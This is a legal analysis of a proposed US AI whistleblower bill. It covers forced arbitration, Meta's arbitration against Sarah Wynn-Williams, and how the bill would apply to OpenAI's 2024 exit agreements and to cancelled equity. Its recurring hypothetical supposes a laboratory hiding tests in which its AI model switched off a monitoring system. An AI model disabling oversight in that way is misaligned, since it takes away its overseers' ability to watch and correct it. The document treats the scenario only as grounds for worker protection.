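The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written promise to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" unless an ordinary contract defence, such as fraud or duress, defeats it. If a worker who made that promise sues in court, the employer can ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator. In arbitration, the worker has no right to a jury, the hearing is usually private, and a court can overturn the result only on narrow grounds, such as corruption. In 2001 the Supreme Court limited the Act's exemption for employment contracts to those of transport workers.

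Meta has relied on this default against former employees. In 2025, a federal judge in New York sent to arbitration a retaliation suit by a former employee who had complained about the company's treatment of women, according to Mealey's *Meta’s Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act ‘Retaliation’ Suit* (2025). A 2022 law lets workers avoid arbitration agreements in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, but the judge found that the suit did not adequately allege harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025). A group of former employees also says Meta used AI to pick disabled workers for layoffs. In August 2026, a California judge thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration too, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026).

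In the 2012 case CompuCredit v. Greenwood, the Supreme Court explained how clear Congress must be when it restricts arbitration. A federal law required credit repair companies to tell customers they had "a right to sue", and it voided any waiver of the customers' rights. Customers argued that this freed them from an arbitration clause, but eight of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that customers kept their legal protection because an arbitrator could still hold the company liable. He added that Congress had used much plainer words in other laws when it wanted to restrict arbitration.

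In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that workers who had agreed to arbitrate individually could not bring group wage claims in court, despite a law protecting their right to act together. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a law overrides the Arbitration Act only if Congress's intention to do so is "clear and manifest". One of his examples of clear enough wording was "No predispute arbitration agreement shall be valid or enforceable", which Congress had put in whistleblower laws in 2010.

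A ban on waivers that does not mention arbitration is therefore weak protection against it. In Robertson v. Intratek (2020), the Fifth Circuit sent a retaliation claim under section 4712, the federal contractor law, to arbitration because that law's ban on waivers does not mention arbitration. The AI bill mentions arbitration but does not use the sentence that Gorsuch quoted.

### "Prior to seeking relief"

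Congress added that sentence to Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, in the provision now numbered 18 U.S.C. 1514A(e). The Senate text of the AI bill follows the first half of that provision but omits the second.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1514A(e) | AI bill, section 3(c) |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | Rights and remedies may not be "waived" | Rights and remedies may not be "waived or altered" |
| Arbitration as an example of a waiver | "including by a predispute arbitration agreement" | Any agreement requiring arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief under subsection (b)" |
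| Separate rule on arbitration | A predispute agreement is invalid if it requires arbitration of a dispute under the section | None |

Suppose the engineer who reported the hidden monitoring tests had agreed, when she was hired, to arbitrate any dispute with the laboratory. After the laboratory fires her, she files a complaint with the Labor Department, waits 180 days without a decision, and sues. The laboratory asks the judge to send the case to an arbitrator.

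The laboratory would argue for a narrow reading of section 3(c). The engineer has already sought relief under subsection (b) by complaining to the department, without having to arbitrate first. Her agreement requires arbitration instead of a lawsuit, which is different from arbitration "prior to" one. On this reading, the bill forbids only preliminary requirements, such as a clause requiring 60 days of mediation before a worker may contact the department. The laboratory would add that Congress knew how to write an outright ban, because it had done so in Sarbanes-Oxley.

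The engineer would answer that subsection (b) offers two routes to relief, the department and the court, and that her agreement would make her arbitrate before going to court. The word "including" also makes arbitration an example of what the general ban covers. That ban extends to agreements that "alter" a remedy, and replacing the jury trial the bill provides with a private hearing substantially alters it. The narrow reading would also have an odd result, since a laboratory could prevent her lawsuit altogether but could not delay it by requiring two months of mediation.

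The text and its purpose favour the engineer. Gitau and colleagues also read the bill as ending the use of pre-dispute arbitration clauses against whistleblowers. But the laboratory has a credible argument, because CompuCredit shows that a law can refer to lawsuits without guaranteeing one, and judges have rarely had to decide what "altered" adds. Even a losing argument could delay the case, since the Arbitration Act lets an employer appeal immediately when a judge refuses to order arbitration. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding the Sarbanes-Oxley sentence that the bill lacks.

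The bill is broader than Sarbanes-Oxley because it also covers mediation and is not limited to agreements made before a dispute. If the engineer agreed after her dismissal to arbitrate her claim, Sarbanes-Oxley's clause would not block the agreement, but section 3(c) of the bill might let her change her mind and sue. That could make a laboratory reluctant to offer arbitration even to a worker who preferred it for its speed or privacy.

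### Protected claims joined to ordinary ones

Courts have applied the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on forced arbitration only to claims brought under Sarbanes-Oxley. Boris Khazin told his superiors at TD Ameritrade that one of the firm's products did not comply with securities rules, and later lost his job. He sued under a different whistleblower provision, which offers double back pay and was created by the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which also added the Sarbanes-Oxley ban. The Third Circuit sent him to arbitration in Khazin v. TD Ameritrade in 2014. Congress had added the ban to several whistleblower laws in 2010 but not to the provision Khazin used, and the judges treated the omission as deliberate.

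Armand Santoro tried to use the ban even though he had no whistleblower claim. Accenture dismissed him in 2011, and he sued for age discrimination, among other things. He argued that the 2010 law invalidated his whole arbitration agreement because the agreement made no exception for whistleblower disputes. The sentence that invalidates agreements "if the agreement requires arbitration" of a protected dispute gives him some support when read on its own. In Santoro v. Accenture, also in 2014, the Fourth Circuit decided that Congress had meant only to keep whistleblower claims out of arbitration, so the agreement remained valid for all other claims.

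Erin Daly sued Citigroup for sex discrimination and retaliation, bringing the retaliation claims under both Sarbanes-Oxley and the provision Khazin had used. In Daly v. Citigroup in 2019, the Second Circuit sent all of her claims to arbitration except the one under Sarbanes-Oxley, which it dismissed because she had not first taken it to the Labor Department as the law requires. Under the AI bill, an engineer who missed the 90-day deadline to complain to the department would likewise lose the one claim that section 3(c) keeps out of arbitration.

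If she met the deadline, she might still have to pursue her claims in both court and arbitration. Suppose she claims retaliation under the AI bill, sex discrimination under Title VII, and an unpaid bonus of $90,000. On the broad reading of section 3(c), a jury would hear the retaliation claim. The laboratory could send the other two to arbitration. Under Dean Witter Reynolds v. Byrd, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a judge must allow this even if splitting the case is inefficient. A claim under California's whistleblower law would also go to the arbitrator, although it arose from the same report and dismissal as the retaliation claim.

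The arbitrator might well finish before the court does. If the arbitrator found that the laboratory had dismissed the employee for missing deadlines, the laboratory would ask the court to treat that finding as settled, or at least to let the jury hear it. The judge could refuse, but the employee would have to spend money arguing the point. She could ask for a pause in the arbitration, or give up the smaller claims.

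The 2022 law on sexual harassment avoids much of this because it makes an arbitration agreement unenforceable for a "case" that relates to the harassment dispute. In Johnson v. Everyrealm (2023), a federal judge in New York held that "case" covers every claim in the lawsuit. If the AI bill used the same word, the engineer could keep all her claims in court, though employers would complain that adding one whistleblower claim could then keep an ordinary pay dispute in court despite a valid arbitration agreement.

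### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

An employer can also use an arbitration clause to take action against a worker. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, fired her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement. Meta has told a court that she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she signed under duress. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that she also needed the agreement to keep her family's health insurance and to recover more than $300,000 she had spent on work expenses, including executives' hotel rooms. She says Meta still owes her most of that money.

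The agreement forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its staff, its products or her departure. It also barred her from receiving money from any claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. Disputes over the agreement's terms went to the American Arbitration Association, a private body.

In April 2024, Wynn-Williams gave the Securities and Exchange Commission a 78-page report about Facebook's dealings with China and its testimony to Congress. Her publisher announced her memoir, *Careless People*, on 5 March 2025. Two days later, Meta began arbitration against her and the publisher and asked for an emergency order. She says Meta sent notice of the hearing to an e-mail address she no longer used, and the arbitrator held it without her.

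The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March, the day after Wynn-Williams's book came out. He ordered her to stop promoting it, to stop criticising Meta whether or not her statements were true, and to retract earlier criticism where she could. Without the order, he wrote, Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had no power over the publisher, which had not signed an arbitration agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

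On 31 March he refused to lift the order. According to Wynn-Williams, he suggested she could not even have "informal discussions with legislators", because they might repeat the book's claims in public. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for the testimony.

Meta is asking the arbitrator for $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, along with other damages and her book earnings that it attributes to those breaches. In March 2026 it asked for a further $1,500 for each alleged breach of the emergency order. It later complained about her appearance at a literary festival in Wales because the other panellists were critics of the company, although she had sat on stage without speaking.

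Wynn-Williams sued in a California federal court in June 2026 to overturn the order and stop the arbitration. She argues, among other things, that the 2022 law voids the arbitration clause because the book describes sexual harassment by her manager. None of her ten claims relies on a law against whistleblower retaliation. Meta responded that she was using the courts to sell books and that an arbitrator had already ruled the book broke her agreement, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*. Wynn-Williams says the emergency order contains no findings about what is in the book.

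The judge heard argument in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the order.

### An arbitration that the employer begins

Suppose a former policy director of an AI laboratory had signed the same agreement and done the same things, and her disclosures concerned dangerous AI. Section 3(c) probably would not stop the laboratory from starting arbitration. It prevents an agreement from forcing her to arbitrate before seeking relief for retaliation, but the laboratory would be pursuing its own claim for breach of contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley clause has the same limit, because it applies to disputes "arising under" the whistleblower law.

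She could argue to the arbitrator that some of her statements were protected and that section 3(c) makes her promise unenforceable against those statements. That defence should succeed for her report to the Commission and her Senate testimony. But the arbitrator would decide it, and courts generally cannot correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes.

Her other option would be to complain to the Labor Department that the arbitration was itself retaliation. She would probably lose if the arbitration was over the book. A laboratory that acted two days after the publisher's announcement, and almost a year after her report to the Commission, could easily show that it was responding to the book, which is not a protected report.

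The laboratory would find it much harder to defend a demand for $50,000 over her testimony. The bill protects giving information to "any Member of Congress", whether at a hearing or in private, and the demand itself would identify her testimony as the reason for the penalty. She would have a similar case if the laboratory asked an arbitrator to forbid her to talk to members of Congress about the danger. The bill would not protect her conversations with members of the European Parliament. And if the laboratory also claimed $50,000 for each of ten newspaper interviews, she would still face $500,000 in claims after defeating the one over her testimony.

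The laboratory might argue that the First Amendment protects its right to bring a claim. In Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not halt an employer's lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, even if the employer had sued to retaliate. The argument is weaker for arbitration, because the decision rests partly on the right to petition the government, and an arbitrator is a private person.

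Delay would be a bigger problem for a worker under the AI bill. She may have to wait 180 days before she can ask a federal judge for anything, while Meta obtained its order five days after asking. The early court orders that Gitau and colleagues propose would help if a judge could use one to pause an arbitration. A more direct amendment would make arbitration agreements unenforceable for any claim based on a protected report, whichever side brings it.

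### Agreements signed before the law

The bill sets no effective date, so it would apply from the day the President signed it. It also does not specify whether section 3(c) covers agreements that workers have already signed. If those agreements are not covered, a laboratory could keep enforcing arbitration clauses that workers signed before that day.

After 2010, courts disagreed about whether the Sarbanes-Oxley clause applied to existing agreements, because it did not mention them either. They applied a 1994 Supreme Court decision, Landgraf v. USI Film Products. Under that decision, courts presume that a new law does not take away rights people already had or attach new consequences to what they have already done. However, rules about which tribunal hears a case can usually apply at once.

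In Pezza v. Investors Capital in 2011, a federal judge in Massachusetts put the arbitration ban in the second group. The judge reasoned that the ban only moved the dispute from an arbitrator to a court, so it applied even though the agreement and the alleged retaliation were both older than the law. A year later, in Taylor v. Fannie Mae, a judge in Washington decided that the ban took away a contractual right, and enforced the older agreement. The trial judge in Khazin took the same view. On appeal, the Third Circuit decided Khazin on the other ground, so it did not settle the question for its region.

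A worker under the AI bill would have a better argument than the workers in those cases. In 2010, employers already had the right to arbitrate Sarbanes-Oxley claims, and the new clause took it away. The AI bill would create the claim and limit its arbitration at the same time. A laboratory that signed an agreement in 2024 could not have relied on arbitrating a claim that did not yet exist, though it would argue that its clause covered "any and all disputes", including future ones. The general ban also refers to "any" agreement, with no exception for old ones. A court would therefore probably apply section 3(c) to an existing agreement if the retaliation happened after the bill became law.

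The Act would not, however, cover retaliation that happened before it became law, because under Landgraf courts presume that Congress did not intend to punish employers for conduct that was legal at the time. An engineer dismissed a month before the President signed the bill would have no claim for the dismissal. If the laboratory gave her a bad reference because of her report a month after the signing, she could have a claim for that, even though she made the report before the bill became law.

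Congress specified the timing in the 2022 law on sexual harassment, which applies to any dispute or claim that arises on or after the date of enactment. It therefore covers agreements signed before that date, but not disputes that arose before it. The same wording in the AI bill would spare workers several years of conflicting decisions like those that followed the 2010 law.

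## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements tested against the bill

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that released the company from legal claims, bound them to secrecy and barred them for life from criticising it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Section 3(c) would greatly weaken such an agreement. But a worker whose equity the company cancelled would also need a claim under section 3(a), which requires a protected report. OpenAI put the same pressure on people who had reported nothing.

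### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which give the holder a share of the company's future profits. The units vested on a schedule, and staff assumed they would always keep them once vested. Because OpenAI was a private company, holders could usually sell units only at a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy from staff. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

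*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the exit terms on 17 May 2024. The non-disparagement clause lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Five days later, Vox published some of the documents. OpenAI's separation letter required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In at least two cases, the papers expired after only seven days, and the company resisted requests for time to find a lawyer. One representative wrote that the effect on equity was "true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book".

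Companies normally offer something new, such as severance, in exchange for a release, but OpenAI offered only what the worker had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI employed the staff, and its executives signed the exit papers, but a separate company, Aestas, handled the equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed Aestas's incorporation documents in April 2023. Under those documents, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could sell at a tender offer. CNBC found another clause that let the company buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. This worried people who had told the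 tax authorities, when they received their units, that the fair market value was $0. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or bought it back for nothing.

OpenAI could also pressure former employees by restricting their equity sales. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be able to sell them. He would have kept the units but might have waited years for any money. Even former employees in good standing could sell no more than $2 million of equity in at least two tender offers, while current employees could sell $10 million.

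### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He found the equity hard to value, but news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. If those figures are right, the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left.

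Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement left him free to criticise OpenAI, but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Kokotajlo kept his units in the end, according to Sizzltek wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The Aestas documents did contain the cancellation clause, though Altman may have signed them without reading them closely.

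On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have had no reason to say so.

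The message left open whether OpenAI could still bar people from tender offers. One former employee asked the company about this in late May and had no answer when CNBC reported on the problem in June. Later that month, OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit, stopped excluding people who had joined competitors, and promised not to force anyone to sell units back, according to CNBC (2024). Current staff would still have priority if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules for a new tender offer at $210 a share.

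### Anthropic's terms and the policies since

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. AIWI's account does not mention any threat to vested equity, which was the most unusual feature of OpenAI's agreements.

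OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises that employees may report to government agencies. The Information said the update followed similar steps by Anthropic. AIWI is not sure that OpenAI's promise against retaliation is legally binding. It also cites a January 2026 index by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which scored companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating this explicitly, OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta and xAI received 0.

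These policies are better than the 2024 terms, but a company can rewrite its own policy. The bill would give workers rights that an employer could not withdraw.

### Three people who leave with the same papers

Suppose the bill has become law and an AI laboratory uses OpenAI's original exit agreements. A security engineer, a forecaster and a policy adviser leave, each with vested units worth $1.7 million, and the laboratory later cancels their units.

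The former employees are covered individuals under the bill. The laboratory is their employer because it paid them for their work, partly in units. Those whose units still entitle them to future profits also have a good answer to the argument that a former employer no longer "pays" them. The company that holds the equity might not count as an employer, because nobody works for it. But section 3(a) forbids a laboratory to retaliate "directly or indirectly", so the laboratory could not avoid liability by having an affiliate cancel the units.

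Cancelling the units would also be the kind of treatment that section 3(a) forbids, because an employer that takes pay back after someone leaves is clearly changing the terms of "post-employment". The three cases therefore depend mostly on why the laboratory cancelled the units.

### The engineer who signs and later testifies

The engineer signs and keeps her units. A year later she testifies to a Senate committee that the laboratory has not fixed a flaw that could let an outsider copy the weights of its newest model. The laboratory cancels her units for breaching the non-disparagement clause.

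The bill protects giving information about an "AI security vulnerability" to any committee of Congress. For this kind of report, she does not have to show that the laboratory failed to respond appropriately. She would also have little difficulty proving causation, because the laboratory gave her testimony as its reason for cancelling the units. Its contractual power to cancel them at its "sole and absolute discretion" would not be a defense, just as the power to dismiss at will does not excuse a retaliatory dismissal.

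The laboratory would reply that she had agreed to forfeit the units if she criticised it. Section 3(c) should defeat that defence, as it would one based on a nondisclosure agreement. Her release does not help the laboratory either, because she signed it a year before she had any claim over the units.

Her case is the strongest of the three, but it would be weaker if she had also given a critical newspaper interview a week before the hearing. The laboratory could then argue that it would have cancelled the units over the interview alone. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which would be hard if it had ignored similar interviews by other former employees.

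Protection would also depend on what a witness said. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A company could argue that testimony giving only a general warning falls into that category. A witness who described a particular test result or security lapse would be much safer.

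The laboratory might also hear that the engineer has briefed the committee's staff and, without cancelling anything, write to remind her that she could lose her units. The bill lists threats separately, so she could complain about the letter itself. This matters because OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, and the threat alone was enough to make most people sign. The engineer would have lost no money at that point, but a court could order the laboratory to withdraw the threat and pay her legal costs.

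If the laboratory instead barred her from the next tender offer because of her testimony, it would probably violate section 3(a) as well. But she might not find out within the 90 days a worker has to complain to the Labor Department, because OpenAI's sales for former employees typically took place months after those for current staff. She would do well to ask in writing whether she was eligible as soon as she heard of a sale.

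### The forecaster who refuses to sign

The forecaster has reported nothing. He refuses to sign because he wants to be able to criticise the laboratory, and after 60 days the laboratory cancels his units. Kokotajlo expected OpenAI to treat him this way.

The bill's list of protected acts does not include refusing to sign an agreement, which is a problem for the forecaster. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who refuse unlawful orders, but that would probably not help him either, because promising to keep quiet is not usually illegal.

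He could argue that the laboratory's 60-day letter was an unlawful threat. But the bill prohibits a threat only if the employer makes it "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual", and the laboratory sent the same letter to everyone who left. He would have to persuade a court that the ban also covers threats meant to prevent a future report. That reading would suit the law's purpose, since a successful threat prevents the report from being made. However, "done" ordinarily refers to the past, and the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to verb tense in Stanley.

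Kokotajlo would have a stronger claim if he had reported a concern inside OpenAI before he left. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Altman clearly had authority to act, but general advice to spend more on safety may not identify a "substantial and specific danger". If Kokotajlo had warned Altman that a particular model could help someone make a pathogen and that its safeguards did not work, the bill would probably protect that warning.

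He would then have to show that the warning contributed to the loss of his units. The laboratory would answer that it cancelled them because he did not sign, and that it would have done the same to anyone else who refused. That defence could succeed if other people had refused and lost their units too. It would be harder for a laboratory with OpenAI's history. If the laboratory had never cancelled anyone's units before, and first did so to someone who had reported a danger, its only evidence of equal treatment would be the wording of its policy.

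Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a case closer to what the bill would cover. He says he wrote a memo about the company's poor protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Human resources then gave him an official warning. OpenAI's stated reason for later firing him was that he had leaked information, but he says the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned.

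Aschenbrenner's memo would count as a report of a security vulnerability under the bill, at least if he had also sent it to managers with authority to act. A company could dispute whether an outside director is "working for the employer", as the bill requires. If he proved his account, his dismissal would be retaliation. He lost his job shortly before almost $1 million in equity was due to vest. OpenAI offered him that equity if he signed the exit papers, but he refused. An employer can ordinarily attach conditions to money it does not owe, but Aschenbrenner could argue that he would have earned the equity if OpenAI had not retaliated, so a court should include it in his remedy.

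Section 3(c) gives the forecaster another argument. The release would have required him to give up rights under the bill, and no contract can waive those rights. He could argue that the laboratory therefore set an unlawful condition on keeping his pay, and that he should lose nothing for failing to meet it.

This argument has some merit, but the bill gives him no way to enforce it. Section 3(b) lets a worker seek relief only for "a violation of subsection (a)". Section 3(c) makes a waiver ineffective but does not create a claim against an employer that asks for one. The laboratory could add that most of the release concerned other claims, such as disputes over pay, which he was free to give up. A court might strike out the forbidden part and hold that he should have signed the rest.

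He would do better to sue for breach of contract under state law, arguing that the laboratory had no right to take pay he had already earned. He could cite section 3(c) to show that the condition was at least partly void. The outcome would depend on the state's law and on whether the equity documents had clearly made vested units conditional from the start.

He could also report the exit agreement itself to an agency before the 60 days ran out, as OpenAI whistleblowers did in a July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If he reasonably believed that the agreement broke federal law, his report might be protected, because the bill defines "AI violation" broadly. The laboratory would still argue that it cancelled his units because he refused to sign, and a standard letter that predated his report would be good evidence for that argument.

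### The adviser who speaks to the press

The policy adviser refuses to sign and tells a newspaper that the laboratory has cut its safety testing from six weeks to one. The laboratory cancels her units the next day and cites the interview.

The bill would do almost nothing for a former OpenAI employee who gives a newspaper interview, because an interview is not a protected report, even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential. Section 3(c) would not help her either, because it preserves only the rights in section 3.

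If she had sent the same information to a federal agency a week earlier, she might have a claim. She would have to show that the laboratory knew or suspected she had done so, and that this contributed to its decision. The timing would favour the laboratory, which acted a day after the interview and gave no other reason. If the article instead led to a congressional investigation and she gave evidence, the bill would protect her from punishment for giving it, but would not restore units she had lost before the investigation began.

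Gitau and colleagues' proposed exception for public disclosures might protect the adviser if she had first complained within the laboratory and it had failed to respond adequately within a reasonable time. If she had not complained internally first, she could try to argue that there was a serious and imminent danger, but a shorter testing schedule alone might not be enough to show one.

Kokotajlo's position was closest to the adviser's. He refused to sign and then wrote publicly about it. If OpenAI had cancelled his units the next day, he could have argued that his earlier conversation with Altman was a protected report, but he would have struggled to show that OpenAI cancelled them because of it. He kept his equity because the news coverage embarrassed the company, and the bill would not have given him a reliable way to keep it without that coverage.

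### What the engineer could recover

The engineer who testified has lost $1.7 million in cancelled equity units. She has had a new job since she left, so she has lost no salary. The amount she can recover depends on whether the units count as back pay, which the bill doubles, and on the date the court uses to value them.

She would argue that the units were pay for work she had already done and that the laboratory owes them to her. The laboratory would reply that back pay means salary a worker missed because of retaliation, and that the units were property she had already received. It would probably cite a California case about stock options.

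Gautam Shah was a finance director at Skillz, a mobile gaming company. Skillz fired him in January 2018 after finding that he had forwarded a confidential business report to his personal email. The company said it had fired him for cause, which under his contract cancelled all his stock options, including those that had vested. A jury found that the alleged cause was a pretext, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024).

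Shah won his contract claim against Skillz, but the court held that stock options are not "wages" under the California Labor Code. The code defines wages as "amounts" paid for labour, and the court agreed with Skillz that options are rights to buy stock, not money, according to CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not "Wages" in California* (2024). That ended his claims for retaliation and wrongful termination, so he could not recover punitive damages.

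The case does not decide what "back pay" means in a federal statute that never uses the word "wages". A PPU also differs from an option because the holder does not have to buy anything. But a PPU is still not money, and a judge reluctant to award double damages could find the case's reasoning useful. Gitau and colleagues think the bill as drafted probably lets a worker recover lost vested equity. That seems right for compensatory damages, but it is much less certain that the amount would be doubled.

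Shah's case is more helpful to workers on when to value lost options. Skillz's expert calculated that the options were worth $41,032 on the day of the dismissal. The company went public almost three years later, and the expert's alternative method, which used share prices after former staff could sell, put the loss at about $6.7 million. The jury awarded more than $11.5 million, which the trial judge reduced to about $4.4 million. The appeals court approved the use of prices after the company went public, under both California and Delaware law, and Proskauer's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024) reports that the court set the award at $6.7 million.

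The price of AI equity can also change a great deal before a case ends. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $157 billion that October, but a former OpenAI researcher interviewed in *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) thought it could plausibly drop by half. He had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company went public. The table shows what the engineer would receive, before interest and legal costs, if her units doubled in price, stayed the same or halved between the cancellation and the judgment.

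| Remedy | Price doubles | Price unchanged | Price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double back pay, valued at cancellation | $3.4 million | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Double back pay, valued at judgment | $6.8 million | $3.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Compensatory damages, valued at cancellation | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Return of the units | $3.4 million | $1.7 million | $0.85 million |

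If the court decided that units were not back pay, the first two rows would be zero, because she has lost no salary to double. She would then have to rely on compensatory damages or the return of her units.

The bill does not mention restoring equity, but a court could order it as "any other appropriate remedy". It is the most natural remedy for a cancellation, and the parties would not have to argue about the units' price. The order would need to require the laboratory to have its equity company reissue the units and to let the engineer sell them on the same terms as other former employees. Otherwise she could get the units back but be unable to sell them. If she had missed a tender offer while the case was pending and the price had since halved, she could also ask for the $850,000 she lost by not selling. A court that treated the units as back pay might return them and add $1.7 million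 in cash, but it would be unlikely to return them and award the full $3.4 million.

Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill so that back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". That would greatly strengthen the engineer's claim to twice the value of her units. But the amendment would not set a date for valuing the units, and the laboratory could still argue that vested units were not "owed" to her because she already had them. Congress could settle both points by including cancelled equity by name and letting the worker choose between its value at cancellation and its value at judgment.

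Even a doubled award of $3.4 million might not deter a large laboratory. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, according to Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). The award would be less than 0.06 per cent of the total, which is about $6 billion. The doubling would matter far more to a worker deciding whether to risk most of her savings.

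### Whether the bill would have prevented the agreements

Supporters often present the bill as a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. Bullock and Arnold note that the company's promises in 2024 did not stop other laboratories from proposing similar agreements, and they welcome section 3(c) as the solution. AIWI writes that the bill makes restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable. That claim is broadly right for reports to the government, but the bill would not have stopped OpenAI from writing the agreements or asking people to sign them.

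Section 3 does not prohibit employers from proposing unenforceable terms, require them to tell workers about their rights, or impose a fine. An employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer could easily have believed that the agreement prevented her from speaking to Congress. If she then kept quiet, OpenAI would have obtained her silence without violating section 3(a).

Under the bill, a departing worker who knew about its protections could have signed the agreement, kept their equity and still reported a specific danger to a regulator, with a strong claim if OpenAI retaliated. They would still have had to choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticize the company publicly, the choice Kokotajlo faced.

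The open letter that thirteen people published in June 2024 asked for more than the bill provides. It called on companies not to punish public criticism about risk by "hindering any vested economic benefit". It also asked them to tolerate the release of confidential information after other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought this second request was dangerous but said he could have accepted a narrower one that covered discussion of risk without confidential material.

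Congress could forbid an employer to cancel vested equity, or restrict its sale, because a worker refuses to sign a non-disparagement clause or lawfully criticises the company. This narrow rule could cover both the forecaster and the adviser, provided that she had revealed nothing confidential. Employers would keep their trade secrets and could still offer new money in return for silence, but they could no longer make workers agree to silence to keep pay they had already earned.

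## Laws that forbid the silencing agreement itself

A contract term can keep someone quiet even if no court would enforce it. The engineer whose laboratory hid tests in which its model switched off a monitoring system may never have heard of section 3(c) of the AI bill, which should let her report those tests to an agency despite her nondisclosure agreement. If she has, she will probably want a lawyer to tell her whether her report qualifies, and she may fear a lawsuit even if the laboratory would lose it, so she could say nothing to avoid the expense and the risk.

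Some laws therefore forbid employers from writing or keeping such a term. Two already apply to AI companies: a 2011 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule and SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The AI bill has no equivalent ban.

### Evidence that unenforceable terms deter reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the problem between June 2024 and March 2026. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) draws on documents and interviews from four agencies and six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Specialists at most of the six organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive nondisclosure agreements discourage reports. They said courts would probably not enforce the broadest agreements, but employees may not know this. Specialists at two organisations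 added that the cost of a lawyer's advice can itself deter employees from reporting.

These interviews cannot show how many people keep quiet. The GAO chose the organisations for their experience, and several, such as Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, exist to help whistleblowers. Nobody surveyed workers who had signed an agreement and never reported anything.

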